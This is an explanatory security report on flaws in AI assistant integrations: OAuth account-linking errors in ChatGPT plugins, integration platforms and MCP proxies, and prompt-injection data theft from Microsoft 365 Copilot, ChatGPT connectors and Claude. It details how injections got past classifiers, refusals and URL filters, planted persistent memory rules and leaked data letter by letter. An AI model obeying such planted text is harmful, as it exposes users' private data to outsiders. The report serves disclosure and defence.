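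The figure of 27 is uncertain. Ren first says that 27 plugins checked a fixed identifying token and only five used a third-party login. A few paragraphs later, the 27 are the OAuth plugins and the five are those with bearer tokens. Yan and colleagues report 24 and eight for what appear to be the same two groups. Both pairs add up to 32, so the total is more reliable than the split. It is also unclear how many of the 32 exposed private data, because the researchers counted any reply that contained meaningful data.

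When Yan and colleagues repeated the test on 9 April 2024, the number of OAuth plugins that answered had dropped to 17. They attribute the lower figures to partial fixes made after they reported their findings to OpenAI. OpenAI had acknowledged the findings but considered the problems outside its scope to fix, and the researchers do not know whether it passed the findings on to developers. The plugin programme also ended that day, so the figures may have fallen because some developers had already switched off their servers.

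### Counts since the store closed

OpenAI ended plugins for new conversations on 19 March 2024 and for existing ones on 9 April, according to its own notice, which is quoted in *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a thread on its developer forum. Zapier gave the same dates, but later accounts differ. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026), a study of the apps that OpenAI introduced afterwards, dates the end of plugins to early 2025, and Ren writes that a new store replaced the old one at the end of April 2024. OpenAI's notice is the better source because plugins were its own product.

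Nobody appears to have repeated Rehberger's count for ChatGPT's current integrations. Filtering one field per plugin would no longer be enough because, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin can now bundle several connected apps or consist only of instructions for the model. A comparable study would have to count the apps inside the plugins and find out how each one authenticates.

Studies of MCP servers have found very different rates of OAuth use. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, analysed more than 5,200 open-source servers for Astrix, a security company. Of these, 88% needed credentials, but only 8.5% used OAuth, while 53% relied on long-lived secrets such as API keys. Astrix sells protection for such credentials, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026)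 covers 7,973 servers that were live on the internet, of which 30.45% used OAuth and another 29% used static tokens or API keys. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 internet-facing servers and found that 380 had no OAuth.

| Source | Date | What it counted | Used OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embrace The Red | Mid-2023 | 445 approved ChatGPT plugins | 51 (11.5%) |
| Ren | Early 2024 | 343 ChatGPT plugins with usable manifests | 70 (20.4%) |
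| Skverer | October 2025 | Over 5,200 open-source MCP servers | 8.5% |
| *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* | May 2026 | 7,973 live remote MCP servers | 2,428 (30.45%) |
| *Exposed by Design* | August 2026 | 414 audited internet-facing MCP servers | 34 (8.2%) |

These rows don't form a trend. OpenAI had approved every plugin that Rehberger counted, whereas anyone can publish an MCP server. The three MCP samples also differ from one another. Many open-source servers are meant for one person, who can paste in their own API key. A remote server with many users needs OAuth more, because static keys provide no standard way for each user to log in and give consent. That probably explains some of the gap between 8.5% and 30.45%.

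The MCP figures are more useful for checking how well OAuth works as a proxy. Rehberger's filter would miss most of the servers in Skverer's sample that hold credentials. It would also miss some of the most powerful tools in *Exposed by Design*, whose wider pool of 640 servers advertised 687 tools for running operating-system commands without authentication.

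## Errors in linking accounts: ChatGPT plugins, integration platforms and MCP proxies

A plugin or MCP server that uses OAuth depends on software to record which user asked for access, which application the request was for, and which account the resulting token opens. In Rehberger's attacks on ChatGPT, these records were correct, and a web page caused the model to misuse a valid grant. In the cases in this section, the records are wrong, so an attacker can obtain another user's grant, or get another user to use the attacker's, without having to manipulate the model.

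Most of these mistakes happen when the user's browser returns the short-lived code to the application during the OAuth exchange. The code is part of a web address, and a browser will open any address its user clicks, so the application must check who started the exchange and which service issued the code.

### A guessable state value in ChatGPT

In 2023, Salt Labs, the research team of the API security company Salt Security, found three types of flaw in and around ChatGPT plugins. *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024) dates the first discovery to 25 June 2023. Salt Labs reported it to OpenAI on 10 July and published its findings on 13 March 2024, six days before OpenAI closed plugins to new conversations.

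The first flaw was in ChatGPT itself. When a user installed a plugin that required OAuth, ChatGPT sent the user's browser to the plugin's website. The user approved the connection there, and the site sent the browser back to ChatGPT with a code. ChatGPT then installed the plugin and connected to whichever plugin account the code was issued for.

OAuth protects this step with the state value. Before the application redirects the browser to the other site, it generates a random value and ties it to the user's session. The other site has to return that value unchanged along with the code. If the value is missing or different, the application should reject the code, because this user's session did not start the exchange. The state value does the same job as the secret that banks put in their forms to prevent cross-site request forgery. ChatGPT sent a state value, but according to Carmel it was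 not random, and an attacker could guess it.

An attacker could therefore start installing a plugin of their own, approve it, and stop just before the browser returned to ChatGPT. The attacker then had a link containing a code for their own account at the plugin. The link pointed to OpenAI's real domain, so even a careful person might have trusted it. If a victim clicked it, ChatGPT finished the installation on the victim's account without asking for confirmation.

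As the victim kept typing in ChatGPT, the attacker's newly installed plugin could tell ChatGPT to forward almost anything in the conversation. The attack uses text to steer the model only in this step, not during installation. Carmel remarks that many developers see no harm in this sort of bug because the victim only ends up connected to the attacker's account.

OpenAI has since fixed the guessable state value, according to TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins*. The article suggests that this flaw might have let the attack work without a click, but in Carmel's account the victim still has to open the link.

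### How AskTheCode exposed private GitHub repositories

AskTheCode was a ChatGPT plugin that answered questions about a user's GitHub repositories. Its developers built it with PluginLab, a framework for making ChatGPT plugins. During installation, AskTheCode created an account for the user on its own system, asked for access to GitHub, and stored the GitHub credentials in that account. PluginLab's server then issued a code that let ChatGPT connect to the account.

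That server took a member ID from the browser's request without checking that the request came from that member. An attacker could begin installing AskTheCode on their own ChatGPT account, replace their own ID with the victim's, and receive a code for the victim's plugin account. SC Media explains that each ID was a hash of the user's email address, so anyone who knew the address could compute it. PluginLab's service would also return the ID to anyone who supplied the address.

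With the code, the attacker could use their own ChatGPT account to list the victim's private repositories and read files from them. The victim did not have to click anything or be online. Carmel notes that the attacker could also communicate with the plugin directly, without ChatGPT. To prevent the attack, PluginLab needed to check the identity of whoever requested a code. A random state value would not have helped, because the attacker really had started the installation.

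Salt Labs showed that an attacker could take over the victim's account at the plugin, which had access to GitHub on the victim's behalf, and use it to list and read repositories. This was serious because private code often contains keys to other systems. SecurityWeek reported that the flaw could have given an attacker control of the victim's GitHub account, which is a little more than Salt Labs demonstrated. Dozens of other plugins built with PluginLab had the same flaw.

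### Codes sent to the wrong address

Salt Labs found the third flaw in several plugins and used one called Charts by Kesem AI as its example. An application's request for access includes a redirect address, where the authorisation server should send the code. The server is supposed to accept only an address that the application has registered. Kesem AI's server accepted any address, so an attacker could send a victim a login link that named the attacker's own site and receive the code for the victim's account.

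Some other plugins checked the domain but not the rest of the address. ChatGPT received codes for every plugin at the same domain, with a different path for each plugin, so an attacker could substitute the path of a malicious plugin. The code would then reach ChatGPT labelled as belonging to that plugin. Carmel says the attacker could then steal the code, presumably because ChatGPT would send it to the malicious plugin's server to exchange for a token.

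Salt Security (2024) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited these flaws, and PluginLab said its own investigation found no compromised user data. Both companies had a stake in the findings, and neither could see everything that happened on OpenAI's systems. Yaniv Balmas, Salt's head of research, told TechTarget that exploitation was "theoretically possible, but very theoretical", although he expected attackers to succeed eventually. Daniel Kennedy, an analyst at 451 Research, told the same outlet that redirect manipulation was the kind of well-known problem that turns up in any new technology.

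The technique was old, as Kennedy rightly said, but plugins changed who had to defend against it. Ordinarily, a large company such as Google or GitHub runs the OAuth authorisation server and has specialists to secure it. ChatGPT plugins required every small developer who wanted account access to provide one, and Carmel complains that OpenAI's documentation explained how to do this but said little about security.

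### How integration platforms confuse one app with another

The same reversal created a risk that no individual developer could fix. *Universal Cross-app Attacks* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines integration platforms, which connect a user's accounts at many services and act on them together. Examples include Microsoft Power Automate, Amazon Alexa, Google Home and, when it had plugins, ChatGPT. The well-known company behind the platform is the OAuth client, and outside developers run the authorisation servers.

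An attacker can become one of those developers. Luo and colleagues point out that the platform cannot see an app's authorisation server, so the attacker can run it properly during review and change it afterwards. Some platforms also let people share an app through a private link without review.

The first of their two attacks, cross-app account takeover, works like this:

1. The attacker registers an app on the platform, and the victim starts to link it.
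2. The platform notes that the attacker's app is the active one and sends the victim's browser to the attacker's authorisation server.
3. The attacker's server forwards the browser to a legitimate service, such as a file store, with a request for access on the platform's behalf.
4. The victim approves, or the file store skips the question because the victim has approved the platform before. The file store sends a code to the platform's registered address.
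5. The platform still has the attacker's app down as active, so it sends the code to the attacker's server to exchange for a token.
6. The attacker feeds the stolen code into a linking process on their own platform account, which now has access to the victim's files.

Both standard checks pass. The state value matches because the victim started an exchange in that browser, and the redirect address matches because the code went to the platform. The platform wrongly treats the code as coming from the app it had sent the victim to. The file store can't prevent this because the request is ordinary, the platform is trusted and the user is logged in.

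In cross-app request forgery, the attacker instead inserts an authorisation for their own account at a legitimate app, and the platform uses it for the victim. A workflow that the victim thinks is saving documents to their own storage may be saving them to the attacker's.

Luo and colleagues tested 18 widely used platforms and found 16 vulnerable, 11 to account takeover and another five to request forgery. On nine platforms, the attack only required the user to click a link. In Microsoft's case, one click was enough to take over a user's Microsoft 365 or Azure assets without explicit consent. The sample wasn't random, so the result can't be projected onto smaller platforms, but it shows that the mistake was common even among companies with large security teams. *One Hack to Rule Them All*, an earlier talk by Luo and Lecomte (2024), covered more than 20 platforms, including language-model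 platforms with plugins.

Account-linking errors do more harm because users give these platforms so much access. Luo and colleagues found that apps on these platforms usually receive every available permission, including privileged ones, so that the platform can do whatever the user might ask. Anyone who can read, send and delete a person's email effectively controls the mailbox, even without the password.

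### Token managers for AI agents

By 2025 many small companies were building agents, and each agent needed tokens for its users' accounts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Future*, describe how larger AI platforms began to do this work for them. The platform runs a token manager, which carries out the OAuth exchange and stores the tokens. The agent keeps only an identifier for a "connection", which is a record of one token and three other facts:

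connection = ⟨tool, agent, user⟩

The identifier is not a secret. To use a connection, the agent sends the identifier and its own API key, and the token manager either returns the token or makes the request itself. This spares agent developers a task that is easy to get wrong, but it also splits the role of OAuth client between two companies. The OAuth standard did not anticipate this split, so vendors invented their own ways to coordinate.

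Any of the three facts can be wrong. A malicious tool can collect a code meant for another tool, as in the account takeover described earlier. A malicious agent can target another agent's users, and one user of an agent can target another user of the same agent.

The last of these was the most widespread. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the (In)Security of OAuth-based Account Linking in Connector Ecosystems*, found 40 vendors open to what they call session fixation. They demonstrated it on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for building and running agents. The attacker logs in to an agent application, starts to link a Dropbox account, and copies the link instead of following it. A victim who opens the link completes the process in their own browser, with their own Dropbox login. The token manager then stores the victim's token under the attacker's account, because the attacker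 started the exchange. If the victim has approved the application before, Dropbox may not show a consent screen.

Here the attacker's account receives the victim's grant, whereas the flaw in ChatGPT's installer gave the victim's ChatGPT account the attacker's grant.

A state value often doesn't catch this. The token manager can check that the same browser left for Dropbox and returned with the code, but the victim's browser did both, so the check passes. The token manager hasn't checked whether the person using that browser is the user whose account will receive the token. PKCE, an OAuth extension in which the client proves that it made the original request for a code, fails for a similar reason, since the same client requests the code and exchanges it for a token. When the browser returns, the application has to confirm that the user logged in there is the one who started linking the account.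 Amazon changed AgentCore to work this way.

The figure of 40 covers ordinary apps and workflow platforms as well as infrastructure for AI agents. It may be low, judging by the researchers' scanner for Android apps. In a set of 27 apps with verified account linking, the scanner missed 3 of the 23 vulnerable ones and raised no false alarms.

Luo and colleagues also found that eight providers of token managers failed to isolate their customers from one another. On Amazon's AgentCore, an attacker could open a developer account and define a connector that forwarded users to Dropbox. Amazon used one redirect address for all customers and connectors, so a victim's Dropbox authorization code returned to that address and then went to the attacker's connector. Even a company that let only its own staff add tools to its agent was exposed, because the attacker only had to be another customer of the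 same token manager. Amazon now gives each connector its own redirect address and enforces the match between them.

Two of the researchers helped write *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025), which would add newly discovered threats to the official security advice for OAuth. In December 2025 it was a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the standard.

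### How an MCP proxy reuses a user's consent

MCP's documentation applies the term "confused deputy" to a related problem. Many MCP servers are proxies between an AI application and an existing service such as GitHub. They translate the application's tool calls into requests that the service accepts. The applications that connect to an MCP server are its clients.

An MCP proxy has two OAuth relationships, one with its clients and one with the outside service. Each client gets its own ID from the proxy and may be able to register automatically. But the outside service may not offer automatic registration, so the proxy's operator registers there once, and the proxy uses that one fixed ID for all its clients. Their requests therefore all appear to the outside service to come from a single application.

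Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists four conditions for the attack. The proxy uses a fixed client ID with the outside service, and it lets clients register themselves. The outside service sets a cookie once a user has consented, so that it need not ask again. Finally, the proxy doesn't ask for its own consent for each client. When all four are true, an attacker can proceed as follows:

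1. The victim connects a legitimate client through the proxy and approves access at the outside service. The service leaves a cookie in the victim's browser to record consent for the proxy's fixed ID.
2. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a web address they control as its redirect address.
3. The attacker sends the victim a link that requests access for the new client.
4. The victim clicks, and the proxy passes the request to the outside service under the usual ID. The service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen.
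5. The outside service approves the request, and the proxy issues a code of its own for the new client. It sends the code to the address on file, which is the attacker's.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token to the MCP server and can now use the outside service as the victim.

The victim consented only to the first client, but the outside service recorded this as consent to the proxy because the only client ID it received was the proxy's. Similarly, Tymshare's operating system allowed a write to a file because the compiler had permission, even though the user who had named the file did not.

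Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports one-click account takeovers in remote MCP servers run by several well-known organisations and attributes them to the shared client ID.

### What the proxy has to check

Since the outside service can't distinguish between clients, the proxy has to. The current specification, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), requires a proxy with a fixed ID to get the user's consent for each client that registers itself before forwarding anything to the outside service.

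Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, the proxy keeps a list of the clients each user has approved. A request from any other client leads to a consent page that shows the client's name, the permissions it is requesting at the outside service, and the address that will receive the tokens. If the proxy stores consent in a cookie, the cookie must be specific to that client, since one that recorded only that the user had consented would recreate the original problem. The proxy must also prevent other sites from loading the page in a frame, because an attacker could otherwise hide it under something harmless and trick the user into clicking "approve".

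The redirect address in each request must exactly match the registered one, with no wildcards or patterns. This prevents the attack that worked on Kesem AI, in which an attacker takes a legitimate client's request and changes where the code is sent. It doesn't stop a hostile client that registered its own address, because that address matches. The only defense against such a client is the consent page, which works only if the user notices an unfamiliar name or address.

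The proxy must also create a new random state value for each request and store it in the user's browser only after the user has approved the client. When the outside service sends the browser back, the proxy compares the returned value with the stored one and rejects any mismatch. If the proxy stored the value before approval, an attacker could skip the consent page by sending the victim straight to the outside service.

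FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, had a similar flaw. GitLab's advisory database entry *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) describes how FastMCP's OAuth proxy failed to verify the user's consent when GitHub returned a code. According to PT Security's *CVE-2026-27124*, the attacker starts logging in to a FastMCP server, captures the GitHub link that the proxy produces, and gets a victim to open it. If the victim has authorised the same proxy before, GitHub skips its consent page, and the victim's browser delivers the result to the attacker's client.

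FastMCP had to check that the browser returning from GitHub was the one in which somebody had consented. A consent page at the start of the process would not have been enough, because the attacker started the process and could have approved the page in their own browser.

FastMCP's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.2.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026), a record in an open vulnerability database, rates the flaw 8.2 out of 10 for severity. That score is based on an attack that needs no action from the victim, which doesn't match PT Security's description, so it is best treated as a rough indication. None of these records mentions an actual attack. The harm to a victim would depend on what the particular MCP server could do.

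### Tokens that work at one server only

Consent rules govern who can obtain a token. Other rules in the specification limit where the token works afterwards.

Suppose a user connects an AI application to two MCP servers, one for their calendar and one run by an attacker. If the same token worked at both, the attacker's server could use the token it received from the application to access the calendar server. To prevent this, the client must name the intended server whenever it requests a token. An authorisation server that supports this feature records the name in the token as its audience. Each MCP server must then check the audience and reject any token not issued for it. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, the protection is incomplete where the authorisation server doesn't support the feature.

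An MCP server also must not forward the client's token to another service. This practice, called token passthrough, tempts proxy developers because it avoids a second OAuth exchange. The server attaches whatever token arrives to its own request to GitHub or a mail service. The outside service may then treat the request as if the MCP server had made it and had already checked the token. Its logs may attribute the request to the wrong party, which makes an incident harder to investigate. Somebody with a stolen token can use the server as a relay, and any limits the server was supposed to enforce on its clients may not apply.

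The specification instead requires two separate tokens. The client's token is valid only at the MCP server, and the server obtains a second token from the outside service's authorisation server. A proxy built this way holds tokens for all its users, so its token store is an attractive target for attackers.

Audience checks don't address prompt injection. In Rehberger's email attack, a token with the right audience would have passed.

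### How the rules developed

MCP's first version had no comprehensive authorisation framework. The March 2025 revision added one based on OAuth 2.1 (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

In June the Model Context Protocol (2025) project reclassified MCP servers as resource servers, which accept tokens but do not issue them. Parecki (2025), one of the editors of OAuth 2.1, explained that a separate authorisation server would log users in and issue tokens. The same revision required clients to name the server a token is for and added a page of security guidance. But Obsidian Security found that, in practice, MCP servers usually acted as an authorisation server for their clients and as an ordinary client of the outside service, an arrangement that makes the proxy attack possible.

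The November revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended that a client publish a description of itself at a web address and use that address as its ID. It also let servers ask for further permissions as a user needed them, so a client would not have to request everything at the start.

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced the current version of the MCP specification on 28 July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), this version deprecates automatic client registration in favour of published client descriptions. An attacker can publish a description too, so proxies still need to ask for consent, but the new method ties a client to a web domain that a user or a proxy can assess. The project's policy allows at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so automatic registration will remain in the specification until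 late July 2027 at the earliest. The proxy attack still applies to any proxy that supports it.

The July version also addresses the mistake behind the cross-app takeovers. Authorisation servers should now include their identity when they return a code, and clients must compare any identity they receive with the one they expected before exchanging the code. Clients must also keep the credentials they use with each authorisation server separate. The identity check has a gap because servers are only advised to send their identity. Older servers may not send one, and Luo and colleagues found that few services had adopted the underlying standard.

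## Data theft through assistants that only read: Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT connectors

A forged browser request that only reads data usually gains the attacker nothing, because the attacker can't see the reply. A language model can pass the reply on to the attacker, and Embrace The Red noted in 2023 that ChatGPT had several ways to send data to an attacker's server.

The 2023 Zapier demonstration used a second plugin to send the data out. Rehberger also describes a February 2024 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that needed only a link. A phishing email caused Copilot to search the user's inbox and hide what it found in the link as invisible characters. The data was sent only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, but within a year other researchers had found a way to steal data without a click.

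### EchoLeak: how one email reached a company's files

Before Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question, it searches their mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats, and adds whatever looks relevant to the model's context. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, reports that Copilot couldn't send email on its own. But anyone can email an employee, and Copilot searches those emails too.

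Aim Labs, then the research arm of Aim Security, discovered the vulnerability and described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). The attack began with an ordinary-looking email. Microsoft used a classifier, a model trained to recognise prompt injection, to keep hostile text away from Copilot. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an assistant. Ravia explains that training a good classifier takes many realistic examples, which are scarce.

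The attack took effect only when Copilot retrieved the email. Systems of this kind commonly convert each passage into a point in a mathematical space and select the points nearest to the user's question. A short email occupies one point, and the attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email with sections on subjects that employees often ask about, such as leave and onboarding, and repeated the instructions in each. The researchers didn't know how Copilot's search worked. Copilot retrieved their email for questions on various topics, but Ravia doesn't say how often.

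Once an employee had asked such a question, the outsider's email and the company's private files were in the same context. The email's instructions were to pick out the most sensitive information there. Ravia compares this to a program with few permissions that uses a Unix "set-user-ID" program, which runs with its owner's permissions, to reach files on its behalf. Tymshare's compiler was in much the same position. (Ravia calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", a term unrelated to OAuth scopes.)

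Copilot's answer could leak stolen text by including it in the address of an image, which the browser would load automatically. Rehberger had described the same method for ChatGPT in 2023. Microsoft had two safeguards against this. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them. The browser also refused to load images from domains that weren't on Microsoft's approved list, but Aim Labs found a Microsoft Teams service on the list that would fetch any outside address it received. The browser sent its request to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker's server with the stolen text in the address. The email had also told Copilot not to cite it, giving compliance as the reason, so the employee saw no sign of where the instructions came from.

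Aim Labs called this a zero-click attack. The employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The attack could leak only material in Copilot's context, such as the conversation so far and the files Copilot had fetched.

### Severity and fix

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. On 11 June Microsoft published an advisory on the flaw, which is listed in a public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2025-32711. In the advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft says that it has fully mitigated the problem, that customers don't need to do anything, and that it published the entry for transparency.

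GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists two severity scores for the flaw, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both agree that an attacker needs no account and no action by the user, and that the loss of confidentiality is high. Microsoft also judged that the flaw affects resources beyond the vulnerable component, which adds 1.1 points, and that it lets an attacker alter some data, which adds 0.7. The first judgment is close to the confused-deputy question because it depends on whether Copilot and the files it can reach count as one system or two.

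Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists fourteen cases of the same kind of attack as EchoLeak from April 2023 to February 2025, before EchoLeak, in products that include Slack, Google Bard and ChatGPT. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft from a production AI system and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. Ravia's narrower claim is easier to defend. Ravia says that in the earlier attacks, the user had to direct the assistant to the hostile content, or the attacker could extract only limited data. In EchoLeak, Copilot found the hostile email through its own search.

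### Three attacks on ChatGPT connectors

In 2025 OpenAI let users link ChatGPT to Google Drive, Gmail, GitHub and other services through integrations it called connectors. Security companies soon published attacks on these connectors: Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* in August 2025, and Radware's *ShadowLeak* in September and *ZombieAgent* in January 2026.

| | AgentFlayer | ShadowLeak | ZombieAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
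| What the user did | Uploaded a document and asked for a summary | Asked the Deep Research agent to go through the day's email | Asked ChatGPT for help with Gmail, or shared a file with it |
| What ChatGPT read | API keys in Google Drive | An employee's name and address in Gmail | Email, other connected data, chat history and stored memories |
| How the data left | In the address of an image | In a web address that the agent opened | Through a series of ready-made web addresses |
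| Where the request came from | The user's browser | OpenAI's servers | OpenAI's servers, or the browser in a weaker version |
| When OpenAI fixed it | After disclosure, on an unpublished date | Early August 2025 | 16 December 2025 |

The document in AgentFlayer contained instructions in tiny white type. OpenAI's check on image addresses blocked Zenity's first attempt, which used an unfamiliar server, but it accepted images stored on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Any Azure customer can store an image there and log each request for it, including any text added to the address. Azure was therefore a legitimate destination that an outsider could use, like the Teams service in EchoLeak. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reported that an attacker only had to share the document with the victim, but in Zenity's account the user has to upload it.

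ShadowLeak was harder to build because the agent had to open the attacker's web address itself. Deep Research, which reads sources and then writes a report, refused Radware's direct requests and treated the address as suspicious. The researchers disguised the request as an authorised compliance check and had the agent encode the personal data before sending it, so the software that opened the address received only a harmless-looking string. Radware reports a 100% success rate for this version but not the number of tests. In Radware's advisory on the same flaw, *ShadowLeak* (2025), a simpler version worked about half the time.

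Sending the data from OpenAI's servers made the theft harder to stop. A company can monitor or block requests from its employees' browsers, but it can't see requests that OpenAI's servers make. Radware also found no limit, comparable to the check on images, on which sites the agent could contact.

OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address before opening it. In ZombieAgent, Radware got around this by supplying a separate address for each letter and digit. ChatGPT opened them in the order that spelled out the stolen text, and the attacker's server recorded the sequence. Each choice among the 36 addresses conveyed about 5.2 bits of information (log₂ 36). No single address contained private data, so a filter that examined the requests one at a time would have found nothing to remove.

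Radware also found a way to make the theft continue. ChatGPT saves notes about the user in its memory and keeps them between chats. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, but ChatGPT could still read memory first and then use a connector. Radware used instructions in a shared file to make ChatGPT store a rule that, whenever the user sent a message, it should read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions. The user only had to share the file once.

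The attack could also spread. ChatGPT leaked addresses from the user's inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same hostile email to each of them. ChatGPT didn't send any email, so denying it permission to send would not have stopped the spread.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI took 81 days to fix it. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI barred the agent from opening links from emails, with some exceptions. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* compares such fixes to a highway guardrail designed after a small car crashed, which may not stop larger vehicles.

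### Why read-only access did not protect the data

None of these thefts required permission to change the user's email or files. A read-only OAuth scope limits what Gmail will do when ChatGPT presents the token, but not what ChatGPT does with the messages it receives. If any of the assistant's output can reach an outsider, an assistant that can read the mailbox can also disclose its contents.

Read-only access prevents some harm, because a hijacked assistant can't delete the user's email or write to colleagues from the user's address. But it is easy to overrate. Radware's advisory recommends that companies begin with agents that do "read-only analysis" and allow supervised actions only after a security review. Yet ShadowLeak started with a user asking for that sort of analysis. The advisory does suggest separate permissions for reading and acting, but its advice works only if companies treat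 opening a web address as an action.

Features that let data out can be hard to spot. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects several cases from 2025 and 2026. The web search tool in Notion, a note-taking service, accepted full web addresses as queries, so a search could deliver data to an attacker. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user without approval, and those emails could leak data through outside images that loaded when the user opened them.

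Lists of approved destinations also failed in ways other than those in EchoLeak and AgentFlayer. Salesforce's list still included an expired domain, which researchers registered. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only certain domains by default, including Anthropic's own. Researchers got the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker-controlled account there.

In July 2026, Ayush Paul used the same letter-by-letter method against Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Anthropic let Claude open only addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, with an exception for links on pages Claude had already opened. Paul built a site that led Claude through such links one letter at a time, and obtained a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memory of past chats. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it has since removed the exception.

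### Willison's three conditions

Willison argues that an outsider can steal data through an assistant that has access to private data, reads content the outsider could have written, and has a way to send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Access to a mailbox meets the first two conditions, because its contents are private and anyone can send mail to it. In EchoLeak, an image in the assistant's answer was enough to meet the third.

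Removing any one condition prevents this kind of theft. Willison thinks the route for sending data out is usually the easiest to remove, since an assistant with no private data or no outside content is much less useful. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, which it began rolling out to personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. The mode limits outgoing requests but doesn't stop hostile instructions from reaching the model. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it removes some functionality and is meant for people at higher risk. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

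An assistant that doesn't meet all three of his conditions for data theft can still do damage. Chat with Code could make private repositories public without sending anything to the attacker. Radware also altered medical history in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice.

The case for removing a condition entirely is weaker if models have learned to ignore planted instructions. Anthropic published evidence for this in August 2026. It had commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its programming agent, Claude Code, in auto mode, where the user doesn't have to approve each step. None of 720 attacks, drawn from 72 scenarios, succeeded against three recent Claude models. This is a strong result, but even if the attempts were independent, it would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.4%. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and a test of a programming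 agent may not carry over to assistants that read email.

### Whether anyone has stolen data this way

Researchers carried out all four attacks as demonstrations, and none of their reports identifies a victim. For EchoLeak, Microsoft's advisory lists the flaw as not exploited, and GCVE's record includes the same finding from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Microsoft had a commercial interest in reporting no exploitation, but it was also well placed to check because it ran both Copilot and the Teams service that relayed the data.

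Accounts conflict on whether the ChatGPT attacks caused real harm. The OECD's AI incident monitor publishes AI-generated summaries, which the OECD says do not represent its official views. Its summary *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* states that data had been stolen before the fix. Another, *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents*, classifies AgentFlayer as an incident, although it describes a demonstration. For ShadowLeak, the OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) says only that the flaw could have led to harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that ShadowLeak is not evidence of a campaign against real victims.

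The claim about ZombieAgent may have started with Radware's publicity. In a company press release (Radware, 2026), its head of threat intelligence, Pascal Geenens, said attackers were "already exploiting" companies' inability to see what their agents do. The release lists that remark among its forward-looking statements, which it defines as those that are not historical fact. Radware's technical account of ZombieAgent describes only its own tests.

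There is therefore no good evidence that criminals used any of the four attacks. This lack of evidence is less reassuring for ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent than for EchoLeak, because a company whose data was stolen through OpenAI's servers would have had no trace of the theft in its own logs. OpenAI could have searched its records for earlier victims, but Radware doesn't mention such a search in any of its accounts.

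## Agents with more rights than the person asking

ChatGPT's connectors used access that users had granted to their own accounts, so hostile text could expose one user's mail but not a colleague's. Many workplace agents have broader access, for example through a service account, a database administrator's key or a credential that several programs share. The company then lets customers and junior staff talk to the agent. In this form of the confused-deputy failure, a user can obtain forbidden data just by asking the agent for it.

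Developers may give an agent one credential for all users because it is easier to set up than a separate login for each. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Agents Under Attack* that shared databases need separate access rules for tables, columns and rows. But if the agent connects through an account with wider rights than the current user's, the database checks that account's rights instead of the user's, and the user may reach data the rules were meant to block.

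### The formal condition

Siu and colleagues describe permissions as a set R of pairs, in which (a, b) means that a may access b. The agent has pairs of its own, separate from those of its users. Their definition of a confused-deputy attack starts with a user who has logged in, and adds three conditions:

- (user, target) ∉ R, meaning the user may not access the target.
- (agent, target) ∈ R, meaning the agent may.
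- The agent accesses the target at the user's request.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee doesn't have access to the HR database, but the agent does because it also does administrative work. If the agent runs the query, the employee gets the salaries.

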